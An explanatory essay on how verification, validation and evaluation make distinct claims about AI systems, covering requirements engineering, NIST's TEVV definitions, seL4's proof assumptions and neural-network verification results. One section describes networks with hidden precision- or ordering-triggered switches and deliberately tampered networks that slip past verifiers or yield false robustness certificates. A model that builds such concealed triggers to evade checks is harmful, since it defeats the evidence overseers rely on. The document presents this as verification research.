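# Verification, validation and evaluation as distinct claims in AI assurance

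## Three different claims about the same system

Verification, validation and evaluation are three kinds of work that engineers do to find out whether they can rely on a system. Verification shows that the system meets its specification, a precise statement of how it must behave. Validation shows that a system built to that specification gives people what they need in its intended use. Evaluation, as most AI developers use the word, means observing and scoring the system's behaviour on chosen tests. "Verification" and "validation" come from software engineering, quality management and the science of measurement, and both terms are much older than large language models. In AI the words mostly appear together, often as TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), the label used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three kinds of work serve assurance,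 which means using evidence and argument to give others justified confidence in a claim about a system, but each supports a different claim.

Suppose a developer is building a chat assistant with a single requirement, that it must not give anyone material help with chemical weapons. To meet this requirement, the developer adds a filter, a second program that reads each of the model's draft replies and flags those that look dangerous. The whole specification is that the assistant withholds every reply the filter flags. Before release, testers send the assistant 2,000 harmful prompts, and it answers none of them.

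An engineer who has gone through the code can make the verification claim that the assistant withholds every flagged reply. A colleague who has studied the filter, the chemistry and the likely users can make the validation claim that withholding those replies is enough to keep material help from all of those users. The testers can make the evaluation claim that the assistant answered none of 2,000 harmful prompts. In a press release, all three would probably become "the assistant is safe", but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

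Suppose the withholding code has no errors, but the filter misses the same chemistry in Hungarian because it was trained on English text. The verification claim is true, but the validation claim is false because withholding flagged replies doesn't stop dangerous replies that the filter fails to flag. If sixty of the test prompts were in Hungarian and the assistant answered them, the evaluation claim is also false.

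In another version of the assistant, the filter never misses, but the code has a fault. Under heavy load, the server sends the reply before the filter's result arrives. The validation claim still holds, because an assistant that withheld every flagged reply would meet the requirement. This assistant does not withhold them all, and it let a few through during a busy afternoon of testing.

In the last case, the filter is poor and the code is faulty, but the assistant still answers none of the 2,000 prompts. This need not be luck, because the developer may have trained the model itself to refuse requests worded like the ones in the test. The model would then have written 2,000 refusals, leaving the filter nothing to flag, and the test would have exercised neither the filter nor the withholding code. The score would be accurate, but it would not be evidence for or against either of the other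 two claims.

### Requirement, specification and environment assumptions

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, explains how a requirement relates to a specification. It separates the machine to be built from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. The definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from the paper use grammatical mood to distinguish wishes from statements of fact. A requirement is optative (a wish) and describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. In her summary of the paper, Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". An environment assumption, which the paper calls a "domain assumption", is indicative (a statement of fact or supposed fact) and describes the environment as it is without the machine or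 in spite of it. A specification is also optative, but a builder can implement it directly, and it supports the requirement.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls a specification "a restricted form of requirement", with enough information for a programmer to build the machine without learning more about the environment. The restriction is that a specification may mention only what the machine can sense or control. The imaginary assistant has access only to text and a flag. It cannot observe weapons, laboratories or the user's intentions, so its specification has to be about flags, even though everyone concerned cares about weapons.

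*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives an older example of the same gap, a lock on a door. The requirement is that only authorised people get into the building. The lock cannot detect who is authorised, so it is specified to open when someone types a valid password. That works in an office where staff remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. In a care home for the elderly, where residents share passwords because nobody can remember their own, the same lock meets its specification but fails to meet the requirement. A proof that the lock meets its specification would be equally valid in both buildings.

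Zave and Jackson's formula states what has to hold for a specification to do its job. With W for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, it reads:

W, S ⊢ R

The turnstile sign means "entails": R can be derived from W and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write D (for "domain knowledge") where others write W, call the formula the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula, and teach it with a traffic light. The specification is that crossing directions never show green at the same time. The requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. Improving the light cannot make the specification alone guarantee the requirement, because lights do not physically stop cars. The requirement follows only if we also assume that drivers obey the law and their cars function correctly. An engineer who does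 not want to rely on that assumption can change the machine, and in their lecture they half-seriously propose steel walls that pop up on red.

For the assistant, the three statements look like this:

- S: for every reply, if the filter flags it, nobody receives it.
- W: for every reply, if it would give material help with chemical weapons, the filter flags it.
- R: for every reply, if it would give material help with chemical weapons, nobody receives it.

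R follows from W and S. By W, the filter flags any reply that would give material help, and by S, nobody receives a flagged reply. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing W. S alone is very weak, because it holds even if the filter never flags anything and there are no flagged replies to withhold.

Treating the filter as part of the machine, and so putting its accuracy in S, does not remove the need for an assumption about the world. The machine's boundary can move. In *From Worlds to Machines*, an account of Jackson's contributions, van Lamsweerde counts sensors as part of the machine early in a project and may leave only the software inside it later. But if S says that the filter must flag every text with certain features, then W has to say that every dangerous text has those features. The argument still has to connect a statement about text to a statement about weapons, and only knowledge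 of the world can connect them.

Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the driver wants to start moving. The controller cannot detect the driver's intention, so it relies on the engine speed. On a hot day the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, and the brake releases when nobody intends to drive. The requirement followed correctly from the specification, but one assumption used to derive it was false. He also cites a real incident that may have had the same cause, the landing of an Airbus A320 in rain at Warsaw. The design may have assumed that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the aircraft is aquaplaning.

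He also requires the specification, the assumptions and the known facts about the domain to be consistent with one another. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a developer whose assumptions contradict each other could derive that the assistant is safe even if it is not.

Real filters miss things, so a realistic W for the assistant would be a rate, perhaps that the filter flags 999 in every 1,000 dangerous replies. About one in 1,000 dangerous drafts would then get out, so it no longer follows that nobody receives a dangerous reply. The total depends on how often the model writes one, which depends on the users. Requirements for AI systems normally take this probabilistic form. Van Lamsweerde notes that it makes arguments from specification to requirement much more complicated, and that engineers had little support for handling them.

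### Verification and validation on the formula

Verification is the claim that the assistant, as built, satisfies S. The engineer may support it with mathematical proof, analysis, code inspection or testing. Validation is the claim that S and W together imply R, that W is true where people will use the assistant, and that R is what they actually want.

That last part can fail by itself. R, as written above, covers only single replies. A patient user could ask forty innocent-looking questions, get answers that give no material help individually, and combine them into the help he wanted. The filter would have missed nothing by its own standard, the derivation would be sound, and R would be true, but the developer would have written down the wrong requirement.

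When the derivation fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible faults: the requirement is wrong or unreasonable, the system does not do enough, or the engineers are not assuming enough about the environment. An added assumption deserves more suspicion than the other repairs because it takes only one line in a document, while repairing the system costs money. They advise going through the assumptions one at a time and deciding whether the system should guard against each one's failure, given how probable the failure is and how serious its consequences would be.

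The evaluation result does not appear in the formula. S, W and R are each about every reply the assistant might produce, while the testers' result is about 2,000 prompts. If the logs show that the model drafted dangerous replies, the filter flagged them and none left the server, the run still supports both S and W for those cases. The number of unanswered prompts alone is not enough to tell whether any of this happened.

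Authors differ on where to divide the formula between verification and validation. Easterbrook includes the derivation in verification, which for him covers two checks: that the program satisfies the specification, and that the specification satisfies the requirements given the stated properties of the domain. Validation then means checking whether the developers found all the relevant requirements and domain properties. This division makes sense because someone can check a derivation from documents, whereas finding out whether W is true requires examining the domain itself. But it makes "verified" a stronger claim, so if the assistant's engineer reports it as "verified" in Easterbrook's sense, she has claimed that withholding flagged replies meets the requirement so long as the assumptions hold. In the narrower sense, she has claimed only that flagged replies are withheld. Unless a report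 makes clear which sense it uses, a careful reader should assume the narrower one.

### The standard definitions

The best-known wording comes from Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, who reduced the pair to two questions in *IEEE Software* in 1984. The question for verification is whether one is "building the product right", and for validation whether one is "building the right product". These questions are easy to remember, but they leave out the environment in which the product will be used. The care home's door lock arguably met both conditions, but for a different building.

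IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, gives fuller definitions. Verification checks whether the products of each development phase satisfy the conditions set at the start of that phase. Validation provides evidence that the system will, among other things, "solve the right problem". One of the standard's examples of solving the right problem is using "the proper system assumptions", which are the same thing as W.

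In measurement science, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements", and validation as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". It gives the example of a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water and may also validate for use on human blood serum. On this definition validation includes verification, so nobody can validate an item that fails its specification. The assistant with the perfect filter and the faulty server would count as neither verified nor validated. On the conditional reading, validation concerns what a system built to the specification would achieve. That reading separates bugs in the code from mistakes about the world, which need different repairs.

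NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard for quality management. Verification ensures that the outputs of design and development "meet the input requirements". Validation ensures that the finished product or service satisfies the requirements "for the specified application or intended use". The two definitions use "requirements" in different senses. The "input requirements" are what Zave and Jackson would call a specification, and NIST likewise explains them as the specifications to which the developer is building the system. "The system meets its requirements" is therefore a verification claim in the standards but a much broader claim in the requirements literature.

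### NIST's map of the terms

NIST published its outline in July 2025 as the plan for a draft it meant to give to the private bodies that write international standards. Evaluation is the outline's broadest term, defined as any determination, by a clear and documented method, of whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are types of evaluation, each "with a particular goal". Testing, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for determining measurable characteristics, is one of many methods of evaluation; interviewing users is another. In NIST's examples, a software provider seeks verification that its AI system meets the specifications it received from a client, an organisation buying an AI system validates that the system meets the organisation's business needs, and a test scores how many inputs from a fixed dataset produce the standard response.

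In NIST's hierarchy, all the claims about the chemical-weapons assistant are results of evaluation, and the run of 2,000 prompts is a test. What AI developers usually call an evaluation is therefore close to what NIST calls testing. A reader trained on NIST's hierarchy could reasonably take "the model passed its safety evaluations" to include validation for the intended use, when the developer may have meant only a set of scores.

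According to the outline, validation, unlike verification, requires knowing the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will run the system. NIST observes that a model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight. The people who can check S in the formula therefore often work for different companies from the people who can check W.

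NIST acknowledges that some key AI terms conflict with standard usage in other fields or vary within AI itself, and gives "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as an example. "Validation" has the same problem. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers hold back for tuning a model, not for checking whether it meets anyone's needs. According to the outline, some requirements also cannot be defined precisely enough for verification or turned into testable criteria.

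The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that leading AI companies support, pressed that last point in its reply to NIST. It argued a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays has tightly constrained inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so writing down what to check is relatively straightforward. The capabilities and risks of a general-purpose model, by contrast, are far harder to specify in advance. If that is right, such a model often can't be verified against what people worry about, because nobody has written an S that covers it. The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish models from systems, since developers add safeguards to a model before they deploy it. For the assistant, sending 2,000 prompts to the model alone is a different test from sending them to the model with its filter, and a report that gives only the number doesn't show which one the testers ran.

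The definitions are still unsettled. At the end of July 2026, a year after the outline came out, NIST's project page still listed the TEVV draft as an outline, while the companion draft on documentation had reached public comment. In August NIST released a separate document, the initial public draft of AI 200-2. Its notice, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. The notice lists the definitions and uses of testing, evaluation, validation and verification first among the matters for comment. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

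In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) reviewed the draft for compliance officers and warned them against thinking that a system can have "passed TEVV". This is a consultant's opinion in the trade press, but his reasoning is sound, because the label covers several claims and passing on one may not establish the others. He would have a manager who sees a passing result ask what exactly passed, and that is also the right question to put to the assistant's developer.

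In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) turn the four TEVV terms into successive steps of an audit that software could run continuously on AI agents. Verification checks results against limits the organisation sets for itself, through explicit thresholds and its appetite for risk. One passage describes validation as monitoring results over time to show that performance lasts. Another describes it as assessing results against success criteria fixed at the outset, when the auditor records both management's claims and the regulatory requirements, so validation depends at least partly on demands from outside the organisation.

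Suppose the assistant's developer sets its threshold at one answer per thousand harmful prompts. The run of 2,000 prompts without an answer meets this threshold, so under TAIP's rules the assistant has passed verification, even though nobody has examined the withholding code. Calling this verification is defensible, because "Answers at most one in a thousand of these prompts" is also a specification, and a test is a legitimate way to check it. But this specification covers only a list of prompts, and a developer who wants to extend the claim to chemical weapons needs a much larger W.

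## Verification: showing that a system meets its specification

Most specifications cover more than a list of prompts. They cover every input of some kind, so the claim that a system meets one usually has the same logical form: for every input that the specification covers, the output has the stated property. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write it for a neural network f as

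x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

D_in is the set of inputs that the specification covers, and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs. In the chat assistant's specification, the covered inputs are the replies that the filter flags, and the acceptable outcome is that nobody receives them. A common specification for image classifiers is robustness, which requires that every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount ε get the same label as the photograph. The specification doesn't cover images that differ by more than ε, so the network can give them any label without violating it.

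One bad output for a covered input makes the claim false. Good outputs make it true only if they account for every covered input.

Engineers nevertheless say "verified" on much less evidence than that. *Product Verification*, part of NASA's systems engineering guidance, allows four methods: analysis, demonstration, inspection and test. If a safety pin must carry a red flag with "Remove Before Flight" in black letters, someone verifies this by looking at the pin, which is enough because there is only one flag to check. A test of a complicated product is less conclusive because, by NASA's own description, it produces data "at discrete points", yet NASA still writes that verification "proves" conformity. Engineers also disagree about what to call the methods. According to the textbook *System Verification*, some use "test" for all four, while a US military standard treats all four as kinds of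 inspection.

Computer scientists often use "verification" more narrowly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe the formal verification of a neural network as producing a mathematical proof that the network has or lacks some property. A reader from outside engineering who sees "verified" in a document about an AI system will probably understand it in this narrow sense, or at least assume that somebody has ruled out failure. In ordinary life, people verify a sum or a signature and then stop worrying about it. The engineer who wrote the document may have meant only that the system passed a planned test. Writers can easily avoid this confusion by naming the method, as in "verified by proof" or "verified by test on 2,000 prompts".

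### A proof by hand

A very small network shows what the narrow sense involves. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and it computes

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each ReLU here is one neuron. The specification is that y is never below −0.5.

The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest values that each part of the formula could take. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so the first neuron's output does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The worst case is then 0 − 1, so we learn only that y ≥ −1.

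This result is inconclusive because the bound is too low to prove the specification, and we have not found an input that breaks it. The calculation treated the two neurons as independent, so it included the case where the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. No input can cause this, because the first outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the second outputs 1 only if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. In Szász and colleagues' terms, interval arithmetic is sound here because any property it proves is true, but it is not complete because it can fail to prove a true property.

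To get an exact answer, we can ask whether x1 − x2 is negative:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron passes the difference through unchanged, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2.
- If x1 < x2, the second neuron outputs 0, and y = x1 + x2.

Neither input is ever negative, so y ≥ 0 in both cases. The two cases cover every pair of inputs, so the network meets its specification by a margin of 0.5.

Two cases were enough because only one neuron needed splitting. The first neuron's input is never negative, so it always passes its input through. In a larger network, any ReLU neuron may be passing its input through or outputting zero, and each neuron that could do either can double the number of cases. Ten such neurons can produce 1,024 cases, and fifty can produce more than a quadrillion. Many combinations never occur, and good verifiers (programs that search for these proofs) discard large groups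 of cases at once, but nobody knows how to prevent this growth in general. Manino and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, which means no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. If we cut the input square into four smaller squares with sides of 0.5 and repeat the interval calculation on each, the lower bounds are −0.5 for two of them and 0.5 for the other two. That is just enough to prove the specification without any algebra. Several leading verifiers use this approach, called branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller ones until a fast method can settle each of them.

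Suppose a tester had instead run the network on 10,000 random pairs of inputs. All of them would have passed. Now add a third neuron, so that the output becomes

y − 3000·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.999)

The new neuron has no effect unless the inputs add up to more than 1.999, but when both are 1 it lowers the output to −1. The inputs that violate the specification fill about one seventy-millionth of the square, and 10,000 random tests would miss all of them more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The tester would almost certainly report the same result for both networks, although only one meets the specification. Testing the corners of the square would expose this fault, but only because I put it in a corner, which is a poor reason to trust corner tests in general. Random tests can support a statistical claim about how often a network fails, but they can't show that it never fails, as the specification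 requires.

### Two hard cases for the definition

If a function's only input is a 16-bit number, an engineer can run it on all 65,536 possible inputs and check every output. This is testing, but it is also a proof, because a claim about every input is just the 65,536 claims about individual inputs taken together. It works like the hand proof, but with 65,536 cases instead of two. The function's output must depend only on the input, since a function that remembers earlier calls could behave differently next time. Manino and colleagues relied on exhaustive testing to establish the right answers for parts of a benchmark, which they then used to grade verification tools.

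Testing can prove that a system meets its specification if it covers every possible input, but this is rarely practical. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can take slightly over a billion values between 0 and 1, so the two-neuron network has more than 10¹⁸ possible input pairs. Checking them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 36 years.

The other hard case is a specification that every system meets. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) considers a specification logically equivalent to TRUE. A single step of logic proves that any program satisfies it. For the small network, such a specification might read "y is at least −0.5 or y is below −0.5". The proof would be correct, and the network would be formally verified by the definition, but we would learn nothing about the network.

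Changing the definition of verification to exclude proofs of weak specifications would be a mistake, because weakness comes in degrees. "Never below −1" is a weaker specification than "never below −0.5", and interval arithmetic proves it immediately, but somebody might have a good use for it. Validation determines whether a specification is strong enough for what people need. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from the word "verified" without seeing the specification.

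### What a proof takes for granted

Even with a strong specification, a proof rests on assumptions about the thing that runs. The clearest published account of them concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the result to hold on a real computer. Among other things, the developers assume that:

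- about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct;
- the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state;
- no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel;
- for the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information could escape.

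The developers say they know the last assumption is false. The proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. They also admit that their treatment of virtual memory is weaker, because they had to work out the necessary conditions themselves and the proof checker could not detect a missing one.

These are environment assumptions, but they are needed earlier than the chat assistant's W, which connected the specification to the requirement. The seL4 assumptions connect the code that the developers reasoned about to the physical machine that runs it. If one of them is false, the kernel may violate its own specification.

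Such a list of assumptions can get shorter. In the original paper, *seL4*, the developers also assumed that the compiler translated C into machine code correctly. On some processors they no longer need this assumption, because an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C. The proof checker could also have a bug, but the developers think this very unlikely and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

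The seL4 developers report no functional-correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, and in their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This is the developers' account of their own product, though it includes unfavourable results. They still run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some check the assumptions, for example about caching. Others check whether the kernel does what the developers intended, which may differ from what they wrote in the specification.

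### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer had argued in *Program verification* (1988) that assumptions of this kind can never be eliminated. He reasoned that we can establish an algorithm's properties by deduction because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical thing. We can learn how it behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing what programs do was "not even a theoretical possibility". He was arguing against Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be deduced from its text.

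In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, since researchers did not claim to offer absolute guarantees, and of ignoring work that applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had made such claims, and that compilers and hardware, in the sense the letter used, were physical systems too. He also denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

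Other critics engaged with the argument itself, and the logician Jon Barwise reviewed their replies later that year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He recounts that Bevier, Smith and Young wanted to shrink the gap by modelling the computer down to its logic gates. They conceded that a physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but argued that if this were a fatal objection, there could be no physical science. Dobson and Randell said that supporters of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program works with the reasons for believing that it works. A proof can be a very good reason for believing that a program works without guaranteeing that it will.

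Barwise thought people were confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A proof of correctness is a theorem about the model. It applies to the computer to the extent that the model fits, and normally nobody can prove that fit, but the same is true whenever anyone applies mathematics to the world. Computers are one of the better cases, because people built them and know how they work. This seems right, and it makes Fetzer's premise much less damaging without refuting it. The blogger egdaylight still makes the fair but limited complaint that computer scientists say "program" when they mean a mathematical model of one.

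To refute Fetzer, Ladkin offered his TRUE specification, which every real program on real hardware provably satisfies. It defeats the bare claim that verifying a program is impossible, but only with a specification that rules nothing out. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, finds Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who thinks formal verification lets us abandon testing altogether. He prefers a critique that his colleague Avra Cohn published a year after Fetzer's, which attacked statements that exaggerated what people had verified.

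The developers of seL4 concede that, even with proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". The practical question that remains for each proof is what its model leaves out and whether that could cause a failure.

### When verified networks fail

For neural networks, the model usually leaves out rounding. The hand proof above treated x1 and x2 as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so even the order of a sum can matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 when worked from left to right, because rounding removes the 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1.

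Manino and colleagues give an example in which rounding makes a true theorem false on the machine. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at a number about three millionths larger. The proof about the two-neuron network still holds, because rounding changes the network's output by less than a millionth and the proof left a margin of 0.5.

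Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a verifier would only just certify as robust. They trained image classifiers and used the verifier MIPVerify, which is meant to decide exactly whether any image within ε of a given one gets a different label. They took a photograph that MIPVerify had found robust and changed its brightness until the verdict was about to change. They then had MIPVerify find the image within ε of the adjusted photograph that came closest to getting a different label, and made tiny random changes to that image until the network, when actually run, gave the wrong label.

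Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of running the network's calculations on ordinary processors and graphics chips, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. The results varied widely with the software: on the harder dataset, a fast method of calculation that rounds less accurately failed for 25 of the 32 images, while another method failed for only six. Because Jia and Rinard constructed these borderline images, 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often verified networks fail in use. But the specification covered every image, so a single exception shows that the network doesn't meet it.

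Jia and Rinard rejected the idea of verifying a slightly larger ε than needed to absorb rounding error, because nothing guarantees that the margin is big enough. They preferred verifiers that track the worst possible rounding error, or networks restricted to coarse numerical steps so that rounding cannot matter. They also asked the makers of rounding-aware verifiers to state which implementations their results apply to.

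Some verifiers already tracked rounding, but an attacker can exploit any difference between the arithmetic they assume and the arithmetic in use. Szász and colleagues hid switches in a network that reads handwritten digits. The switches respond to the precision of the arithmetic or to the order in which the computer adds numbers. One altered network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another, running on the same graphics chip with the same software, was almost always wrong when it processed images singly and almost always right when it processed them ten at a time. All ten verifier set-ups they tried missed the precision switch and the hardest ordering switch. That ordering switch was never triggered in the eight environments they tested, so it shows a weakness in the verifiers more than a practical danger. Szász and colleagues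 concluded that a verifier for deployed networks will have to make strong assumptions about the environment where the network runs.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11 per cent and a wrong one for 3 per cent. They had improved over the years but still could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

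The most encouraging recent result comes from a check that needs less computation. It computes a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes. If the winning label leads by more than that limit multiplied by ε, no permitted change to the image can overturn it. The limit is conservative, so it might leave enough margin to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a checker whose code was formally verified and which calculated in exact fractions. For normally trained networks, he could find false certificates only at values of ε around a millionth or less. At the values used in practice, he found none among ordinary test images.

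Murray then tampered with a digit classifier by adding a million to the output of every neuron in one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. Mathematically this changes almost nothing, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. But the huge intermediate values made the computer's rounding errors about a million times larger. The verified checker still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray showed that at least 24 of those certificates were false. With a similarly altered network for colour photographs, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent. This poses little risk to a company that trains its own network, but a greater one to a company that relies on a certificate to accept somebody else's.

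Murray's replacement requires a larger lead, which includes an allowance for the worst rounding error, and it rejected every certificate he had refuted. It certified only slightly fewer images than before on five of six networks, but on the sixth the share of images certified fell by 27.2 percentage points. He had a proof assistant check the underlying theory, but the program he ran is a separate Python implementation, which he tested and audited but did not formally verify.

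Murray counts a few older verifiers, including DeepPoly and DeepZ, as sound for floating-point networks, yet Szász and colleagues got their switches past both. Both findings can hold because a verifier can be sound for one precision and order of operations and miss what happens under another. Most of the tools Murray surveys, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and five others, still assume exact real arithmetic, though these seven often handle much larger networks than his. Their proofs apply to the network's formula, so anyone relying on one for the running program still has to show that rounding cannot use up the margin.

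## What has been formally verified in AI systems

Researchers have proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft when to turn, predict how soon aircraft parts will wear out, and classify sentences. Nearly all of these networks are far smaller than a language model, and the specifications are narrow. In the best-known case, which is also one of the oldest, researchers proved properties of the networks' advice, but the requirement was that aircraft don't collide.

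### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, receives five numbers about the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five options: stay on course, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

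Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove ten properties of these networks. Earlier specialised verifiers had handled perhaps 20 neurons in a single layer. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. It guesses a value for every neuron, then repairs any that contradict the ReLU rule, one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others, so the search never came near the 2³⁰⁰ theoretically possible cases.

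If we count each property on each network as a separate case, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. One of the proofs took 50 hours. For 42 networks, Katz and colleagues proved that, in the situations they specified, the network never advises staying on course when another aircraft is directly ahead.

Of the 36 violations, 35 were of the same property, that "stay on course" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Violating it turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. The remaining violation was a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers would have to fix it by retraining.

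None of the ten properties is defined in terms of collisions. Each describes one network's output from a single run, but an aircraft gets new advice every second and its position depends on all the advice so far. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the full cycle of repeated advice and aircraft movement. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

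They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could run the networks on every one that mattered. They then started from all the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to find the states that could lead there. If they reached a state where the aircraft were still ten nautical miles apart, the rounded system was unsafe. Otherwise, they had proved the rounded system safe.

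When the proof failed, Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found collisions with the original, unrounded networks as well. They could guarantee safety for the rounded system only by restricting the aircraft's own speed. The collisions show that the proofs about single pieces of advice, even if all correct, did not prove that the aircraft would avoid each other. These networks were early prototypes, so the result is weak evidence about any system now in service.

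### The state of the art in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. Their developers compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In the July 2026 competition, three of the thirteen tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of under two minutes per case (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Some of that gain comes from better hardware, since all three used a graphics chip.

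The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94 per cent), meaning that it either proved that the network meets the specification or showed that it does not. It found violations in 1,182 cases and proved that the specification holds in the other 1,982, which is 59 per cent of all cases. The table gives the winner's results on seven of the 24 benchmarks (sets of related cases).

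| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved / violated / unsolved | Outside the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A stability condition holds across a given range of states | 68 / 12 / 0 | The real drone, whose physics a second network imitates |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence encodings gets the right class | 418 / 662 / 0 | The encoder, and rewordings outside the box |
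| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about single pieces of advice | 139 / 47 / 0 | Whether aircraft collide |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 / 0 / 77 | Images not close to a chosen one |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.7 million | Local robustness | 0 / 36 / 9 | Images not close to a chosen one |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 / 33 / 40 | Images not close to a chosen one |
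| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 / 0 / 0 | Images not close to a chosen one |

The 94 per cent is a fair measure of the tools, but it does not estimate how many networks in ordinary use could be verified. Researchers, including the tools' own developers, propose the benchmarks, and the entrants vote on which ones to include in the main track. The sentence filter alone supplies almost a third of the cases. Some proposers remove cases that are too easy, which lowers the share, while the time limits favour problems that a tool can finish in minutes.

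The number of parameters is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 cases for a network of 138 million parameters, though some of those cases allow only one pixel to change. It failed on 77 of 200 cases for two vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the kind of network that language models use, contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a plain ReLU network, and each kind makes tight bounds harder to calculate.

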